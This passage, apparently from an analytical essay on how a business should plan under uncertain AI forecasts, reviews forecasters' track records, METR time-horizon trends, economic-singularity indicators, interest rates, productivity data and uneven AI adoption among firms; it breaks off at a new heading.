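Ray Kurzweil's record matters more directly, because a three-year budget now extends to 2029, the year by which he forecast human-level AI. In 2010 he reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked volunteers to mark the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they rated about 42% as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers marked more than half as plainly false. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%.

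These graders did not all mark the same predictions, but that can't explain the whole gap. They also differed over how much credit to give a prediction that was nearly right or came true a few years late. For example, Kurzweil foresaw that people would carry small networked computers, and a generous grader might overlook the details he got wrong. A phone manufacturer could have profited from the general idea, but a company choosing which component to buy in 2009 would have needed the details.

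The same disagreement lies behind a 2022 dispute about futurists in general. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, relied on a grading of predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made. He concluded that futurists' record looked "fine", meaning not bad enough to justify ignoring long-range forecasts. Luu examined a different group of futurists, gave most of them very low marks, and thought Karnofsky's reading was far too generous.

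Karnofsky's modest conclusion is compatible with Luu's low marks. A funder that can support many unlikely projects may do well with forecasts that are right a third of the time, because one success can make up for several failures. The bottle maker is building only one plant, so it needs much more accurate forecasts.

### Measured trends are easier

Forecasts of quantities have often done better than forecasts of inventions. Muehlhauser lists several forecasts of quantities that were precise enough to check. In 1980 forecasters put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. Nobody had to foresee a discovery to make these forecasts, and neither quantity could change much in a year.

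In 2016 the physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond studied historical costs for 66 technologies. They modeled each cost as falling by a steady average percentage each year, plus a random change that carries over into later years. They then made forecasts as if from many past dates and compared them with the actual costs. The errors grew with how far ahead they were forecasting, roughly as their model predicted, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

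In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is

s²·(T + T²/m)

where s is the typical size of one year's surprise, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term adds up the surprises still to come. The second arises because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and any mistake in its slope grows every year. With twenty years of data, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about 3.9 times one year's surprise. With only three years of data, it is about 6.6 times.

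Unlike the list in *The Year 2000*, forecasts of cost trends have a series of measurements, a simple rule for extending it, and a tested estimate of the error. But the method works only for things that someone has been measuring for years, and only while the causes of the trend continue. Some trends continue partly because an industry plans around them, as chipmakers did with Moore's law. A bottle maker could use this method to forecast the price of solar power, but not the invention of a cheaper alternative to glass.

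### How forecasters have done on AI

AI forecasters now have a measured trend of their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it is expected to complete in half its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI system attempt each task several times, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

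Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions on this measure, even over periods of a year or less. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If those arguments were right, AI might have reached a time horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. Progress had been faster than in earlier years, but without the very large jump the arguments suggested.

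Forecasters soon made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave 24 hours as her middle estimate of the horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released ten weeks before. In March Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

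Cotra's second forecast may not have been an improvement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks were new and harder, but that figure is much closer to the forecast she had abandoned than to its replacement. The Opus 4.6 estimate had also been very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set contained few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

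Early gradings of *AI 2027* show that forecasters can be too optimistic about one aspect of AI and too pessimistic about another in the same year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Both forecasts were too low on revenue. The scenario put OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The survey's forecasters expected the leading AI companies together to earn only about half of what they did.

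That second error may matter more to a business. Someone who read only the benchmark scores would have concluded that AI was behind schedule, even though customers were already spending more on it than almost anyone had expected.

Grading a scenario also takes judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's measure at 80% reliability was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, because that curve contained an error. By August the AI Futures Project put overall progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey the group was tracking. The group also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort,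 as the scenario had described for mid-2026.

All of these forecasts covered only the next year or two. We can learn something from them about how well people predict AI over that span, but very little about whether anyone can predict it ten years ahead.

### From 27 hours to a month of work

A planner might try to use METR's trend directly. Suppose the bottle maker wants to know when AI will be able to do a programming project that takes a skilled person a month, or about 167 working hours. The time this takes is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

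months = D × log₂(167/27)

An increase from 27 to 167 hours is about 6.2-fold, or 2.63 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so public models would reach 167 hours after about 9.5 months, in early September 2027.

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months, using models from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, the same increase would take about 18 months and finish around the end of May 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's update at the start of 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, would take up too much of the companies' computing budgets to keep expanding so fast. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but a year of fast growth doesn't show that growth will be as fast the next year.

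The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for doubt about how long people really take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less secure, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the November figure contained an error of that size, the wait for month-long tasks would change as follows:

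| True horizon in November 2026 | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |
| 27 hours | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |

So a simple calculation on one of the best-measured trends in AI gives dates from April 2027 to early 2029. That range covers most of the bottle maker's next budget period.

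Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past growth through this easier range may have made the long-run trend look faster.

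### What the time horizon leaves out

Even if the calculation were exactly right, the bottle maker could not conclude that AI would do a month of its employees' work. A horizon of 167 hours would mean that AI succeeded at projects of that length only about half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from an employee. Success also depends on the particular task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a company would need to know which group its own projects belonged to.

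METR also warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people who set the times have no previous knowledge of the project, so they resemble a new contractor more than an engineer who has maintained the same system for years. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people. METR found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

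Recent evidence suggests that AI does much better on work that is easy to check than on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and AI companies can therefore use reinforcement learning. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests they designed useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

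In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks AI completes in their own research with the task lengths that METR's trend would imply for the same models. At 80% reliability, the implied lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

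His comparison has weaknesses. METR did not measure all of these models, so he had to estimate their horizons from a general index of AI ability. Some of the tasks inside the companies may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. But a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds alone, and it is consistent with METR's own warnings.

Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that several people could work on at the same time. If AI can reliably do each piece, and other AI systems can divide up and coordinate the work, it might complete projects far longer than its measured time horizon. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Still, the time horizon could understate what AI can do on large, well-organized software projects while overstating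 what it can do in an ordinary office.

### A year of changing dates

The largest recent revision came in November 2026 and rested mainly on evidence from inside one company. Anthropic had given METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

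Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That speed-up came five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had been grading as too fast. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

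METR's report was the main reason the group moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. Eli Lifland moved furthest, since in February his middle estimate for the full automation of coding, a less demanding milestone, had been the early 2030s. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

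The group checked its new date with several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgment, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated, extended | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

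The results are fairly close together but not independent, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from METR's visit to it. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the forecasts will be too early at once. In August, three methods of predicting the arrival of an automated coder had also given similar answers. That agreement reassured the group and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but the surprise in METR's report came within three months.

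Outsiders can't fully check the new evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the bottom of METR's range, AI itself would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, and the case for moving the dates that far would be much weaker.

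Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the evidence clearly showed that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had expected. But he was only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress once AI had taken over the researchers' work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other forecasters' revised predictions, including those of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also included a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

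### How long a plan based on a forecast lasts

The direction of a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. If the AI Futures Project could tell today that its next update would bring the date forward by a year, it ought to bring the date forward now. A board that sees the date move earlier several times therefore should not subtract another year itself. The group's dates moved later in December 2025, then in 2026 began to move earlier.

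The size of the revisions is more useful to a planner. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a new model and three updates, roughly one every three or four months. Its forecasts moved by more than a year in April and by about that much again in November. A business whose plan works only if one of these dates is right can therefore expect the date to be revised within a few months.

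A plan can last longer if it covers the whole range of dates the forecaster considers possible. In August the group's newest forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A company that had prepared for both early and late arrival would have had much less to change in November than one that had budgeted for 2029. Even a range can be too narrow, though, as the group discovered when something happened that was very unlikely under its most aggressive model.

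At the recent rate, forecasts would be revised three or four times during a one-year software contract and about fifty times during the life of the bottle maker's fifteen-year plant. The board can reasonably let the latest forecast influence the contract because it can soon reconsider, but its case for the plant has to hold up under later forecasts.

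## Whether the economy shows signs of a singularity

The bottle maker's board cannot know in December 2026 whether a forecast for 2029 is right, but if the forecast implies that something observable will happen in 2027, the board can check for it before committing money to the plant. Economists have proposed several such signs. If AI were about to transform the whole economy, and not only the laboratories that build it, income should shift from workers to the owners of machines, productivity should rise faster, and long-term interest rates should probably go up. Statistical agencies already measure the first two, and bond yields show the third.

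### How AI could speed up growth

An economy produces goods with labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). It can add capital quickly by investing more, but not workers. Adding capital alone brings smaller and smaller gains. A clerk's second computer, for example, helps less than the first.

AI would remove this limit if it could do the clerk's work too. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $30 of output a year without any workers, the owners reinvest half of that, and $5 worth of machinery wears out. The stock of machines grows by $10, or 10%, and output grows at the same rate. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the owners reinvest $30 and growth rises to 25%. Growth is therefore steady if technology doesn't change and speeds up as technology improves, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains.

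*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data and data makes more automation possible. Accumulating either data or capital alone gives only finite growth. When both accumulate, each increases the other, and output becomes infinite in finite time, even if each extra piece of data is much less useful than the last. Like the equations with a finite end date, this forecast is conditional. It assumes that machines can replace people.

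### Nordhaus's six tests

The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence of this mechanism in US statistics and proposed six tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). One test concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. If the elasticity is above one, adding capital alone can keep growth going, but if it is below one, the shortage of workers eventually holds output back.

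In a draft that used data up to about 2014, Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. The table shows his results from the draft alongside the Stanford lab's ratings from July 2026.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to make |
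| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Failed | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Passed, but more than a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss large productivity gains | Failed | Dropped, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

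Nordhaus tested for productivity gains missing from the official figures by looking at industries outside information technology. If computers were improving much faster than those figures showed, the industries that use them should have appeared unusually productive, but they did not. He found only two signs of an economic singularity, both changing very slowly, so he concluded that it was not near.

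The Stanford lab had a good reason to stop using the ratio of capital to output as an indicator. If machines were improving rapidly, each one would produce more and the ratio could fall, whereas Nordhaus took a rise as a sign of a singularity.

The lab has added other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. In July it rated two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

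The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because, as the lab intended, an old trend can earn the top rating just by continuing. For each indicator, the lab uses the indicator's behaviour up to 2019 to simulate the range of values that would be normal if its trend had stopped in 2010. A current value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence. Both of the top-rated indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in firms' assets, are continuing long upward trends. Haver Analytics tracked labour's share of US business income to the first quarter of 2026 and noted that many people expect AI to reduce it dramatically but "it hasn't happened yet".

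The bottle maker would feel a change in output or productivity growth much sooner than a change in the composition of the nation's capital. The lab rates output and productivity growth as neutral.

### The slowest essential task

Even very capable AI may not produce explosive growth if some essential work stays slow. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in an economy free and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, ten times as many people are doing them, so output can rise at most tenfold. Computer scientists use the same calculation, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

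output multiple = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

| Share of work affected | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI affects 90% of the work, speeding up that work 100 times instead of 10 would not double output. Extending AI to most of the remaining tasks matters more than making it better at what it already does. This is one reason AI's startling results in mathematics are a poor guide to GDP.

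The limit caps how much output can rise in total, but not how fast. A tenfold rise over fifty years would mean growth of 4.7% a year. Over ten years it would mean 26% a year, which is above Nordhaus's threshold and would feel like a singularity to anyone running a business.

But the calculation assumes that people can move to the work that remains. If AI did all of the bottle maker's invoicing, design and purchasing for free, the company would save money, but its furnaces would still melt the same amount of glass each day. It would need another furnace to make more bottles.

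Nordhaus used aircraft pilots to illustrate why automating the last task matters so much. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. He thought AI would have to cover every human activity, including laying hands on patients and reading bedtime stories to children, before the economy reached a singularity. People also keep inventing new kinds of work, though he accepted that superintelligent machines might automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong unless AI can do everything.

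Demand can also be a bottleneck. If the price of computing halves and customers buy exactly twice as much, their spending doesn't change, and neither does computing's share of the economy, however good the machines become. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that this is roughly what has happened for decades. If customers bought much more than twice as much, AI could take over the economy. He currently thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unaffected, but says nobody can tell for sure.

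### What long-term interest rates can show

Unlike national accounts, which record what has already happened, bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save and more reason to borrow if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and they have no reason to save if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

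The standard formula is

r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and g is the growth they expect in their spending. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a common assumption, and everyone came to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, real rates would rise by 16 percentage points.

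In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong about it.

Rates have since risen. According to Real Investment Advice, the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced them in 2010. The ten-year version sold at a yield of 2.50% later that month.

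To see what those numbers could mean, take the extreme case in which money becomes worthless. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that this could happen if humanity died out, and also if everyone could have whatever they wanted. If investors think there is a probability q of such an outcome before a bond matures in h years, they will pay only 1 − q times the usual price. The yield then rises by roughly (1 − q)^(−1/h) − 1, which gives these increases in percentage points:

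| Chance before the bond matures | Ten-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.3 |

Interest rates are a reasonable test of whether bond investors are nearly convinced that such an outcome is coming, but they would not reliably reveal slight worry. If the theory is right, investors as a group do not think there is an even chance of it within ten years, because that belief alone would add about seven percentage points to a yield that is only 2.5%. But they could believe there is a 10% chance within 30 years, which would add just 0.4 points, and an ordinary change in government borrowing could hide that.

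The recent rise in real interest rates doesn't seem to come from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the neutral real rate, the level expected once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, each of their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the increase, and they called the rest a puzzle. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) identified large jumps in real yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the start of the US–Iran war.

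Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and also found that yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The falls lasted about six weeks and were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their date for general AI. So good news about AI progress coincided with lower rates, the opposite of what the simple argument implies.

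Investors may have taken the releases to mean slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. In the simple model, the average release would have reduced expected growth in spending by about 0.05 points a year. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that allow expected growth to rise. The gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they earn and put some of it into safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that yields could also fall because AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of models that anyone could download.

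Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who expects AI to raise the neutral rate by increasing investment and reducing saving, with the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, who thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation and so leave room for lower rates. Maresca (2025) argues in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that if households expect wealth to determine who benefits from AI, they will compete to accumulate it, which could also push up rates well before any breakthrough.

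Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, which affect how much people save. For example, someone who expects AI to produce much better medicine in twenty years may save more now to afford it. Betting on the end of money also offers little profit, since the winner could not spend the proceeds. A trader who thinks the market is wrong can gain only if other investors change their minds in time.

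A real yield of 3% has so many possible explanations that the board should not treat it as evidence for or against a singularity. A rise of several percentage points with no war, tariff or budget crisis to explain it would deserve much more attention.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The construction of data centres is already a very visible economic effect of AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. But Furman estimated in November that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

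Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare what happened with a scenario in which such spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of the excess went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US GDP. Higher share prices also encouraged people to spend more. Together, the extra investment and the higher share prices raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

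Furman's earlier and more famous figure was that information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That figure compared investment with total growth, without subtracting imported equipment. Furman said at the time that it did not show the economy would have stood still without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

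The boom may even have hurt ordinary manufacturers. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year. The bottle maker would badly overestimate demand from other factories if it relied on headline investment figures.

His simulation leaves out productivity gains from using AI, which a singularity would require. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, offers the most optimistic reading. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its 1.4% average over the previous decade. The economy kept growing although employers added only 181,000 jobs.

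Other explanations fit the same data. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that puts underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of the investment boom. Tighter immigration policy also raised average output per worker by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Brynjolfsson's own lab rated labour productivity growth as neutral in July because it showed no break from recent levels. One year of strong productivity growth is not unusual enough to show which explanation is right.

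In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent improvement mostly had older causes. They still expect large and lasting effects, and think productivity growth may increase further over the next several years.

Projections of those effects vary enormously. In Furman's model, data-centre building adds about 0.45% to GDP by the end of 2028 if spending levels off, or 0.7% if it continues to grow by half a percent of GDP a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, also considers productivity. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive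 work by then, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

The board can look for a rapid fall in labour's share. In the extreme scenario, the share would fall 15 points over about four years, an average of almost four points a year and far faster than the slow decline Nordhaus was measuring. Most of the fall could come at the end, however, so a steady share in 2027 would not rule out the scenario.

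### Whether the accounts are only late

People who believe the singularity has begun can reply that gains in laboratories come before gains in national accounts. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors. The hours that companies spend adapting to AI count as labor input before they produce anything to sell. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was coming out of this investment phase.

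Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which gives this reply some support. It is a good answer to anyone who takes ordinary GDP figures as proof that AI is not improving quickly. But a delay of unknown length can explain any disappointing figure, so it should not make anyone more confident in a predicted date. Brynjolfsson's version can at least be checked, because he would have been wrong about the end of the investment phase if productivity growth went back to 1.4% and stayed there for several years.

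*Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports an interview in which the economist Michael Spence said the biggest economic transformation in history might barely show up in the statistics. If he is right, national accounts can't confirm or refute the transformation, and a business would have to look at its own orders and costs instead.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2029. Because of the delay, it puts the chance of seeing ordinary figures in 2026 at 90% if the transformation is coming and 100% if it is not. Seeing ordinary figures should then lower its estimate only from 30% to about 28%. The same figures are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the whole economy, because a change that large should show up in them.

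Even ordinary economic figures can change after a board has used them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US employers had added 584,000 jobs in 2025, but in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 181,000. Brynjolfsson's case for a productivity take-off relied on the revision, so a board that met in December 2025 could not have considered his argument.

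## Whether businesses would live in different economic realities

National productivity could grow at its usual pace even if a few companies improved rapidly and the rest didn't improve at all. Stripe wrote in its latest annual letter that "the economy bifurcated" in 2025. If the split were large enough, the bottle maker could learn very little from AI companies and their suppliers, and might ruin itself by copying them.

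The claim that businesses live in different economic realities can mean three things. The weakest version is that some firms grow much faster than others. A stronger version is that firms' costs and competitors differ so much that a sound strategy for one would ruin another. The strongest is that firms trade in separate economies. Companies that run on AI would buy from and sell to one another, and their booms and shortages would hardly affect anyone else.

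Unequal growth is normal, so finding some of it is weak evidence that businesses live in different economic realities. Separate economies would help a firm that wanted to ignore AI, because its customers, suppliers and wage bill would stay as they were. The most worrying case for a board is one in which firms share a market but operate under different conditions, because rivals could then use methods that its own firm cannot afford.

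The argument that AI will divide businesses in this way has three premises:

1. Firms adopt AI unequally.
2. An early advantage compounds, so leaders pull further ahead.
3. Firms that fall behind cannot catch up.

If all three premises are true, growth will become more and more unequal, and firms will probably face different conditions. But the premises do not show that firms would operate in separate economies, because a firm that has no hope of catching up with the leader can still buy electricity from the same grid.

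### Unequal adoption

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all businesses had, but the share was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The overall share has since risen to 25.0%, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported shares above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

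Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30% in February, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50.

Manufacturing ranks in the lower half of industries nationally for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. But it may be catching up. Among the five large sectors compared in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), manufacturing had the fastest growth over the year in how many people use generative AI for work.

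Other surveys give much higher figures. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of those respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, whereas most businesses in the Census survey are small. Weighting by employment also raises the figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, but these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

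Firms clearly adopt AI unequally, but this matters to the argument only if adopters gain something that others do not. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June in which only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That was about the same as a year earlier, although the share that had moved beyond pilot projects rose from 38% to 44%.

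About 6% of respondents worked for what McKinsey calls AI high performers, organisations that attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and describe its effect as significant. That is a low threshold for a different economic reality. If the bottle maker had an operating profit of $20 million a year, it could meet the 5% threshold with a $1 million gain from AI, and ordinary events such as a mild winter or a good contract for sand might bring the same gain.

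*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found even smaller effects. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. If they are right, a typical firm that ignored AI would be only slightly behind by 2029. But they answered before the much stronger models of late 2026 came out, and forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

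Both surveys rely on managers' impressions, and AI may not be the reason its users do better. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at firms that were already more productive, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a correlation between commercial performance and how widely a firm uses AI. Well-run firms may earn more and also adopt new tools sooner. For now, firms differ far more in how much they use AI than in any profit researchers can trace to it.

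The way firms use AI may matter more than whether they use it. In the Census paper, 23% of firms had workers who used AI in their tasks, and 18% used it in a business function. Most firms in each group confined it to a few uses. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others. Large organisations are moving faster with agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The share using agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40% in a year at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

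### Whether a lead grows

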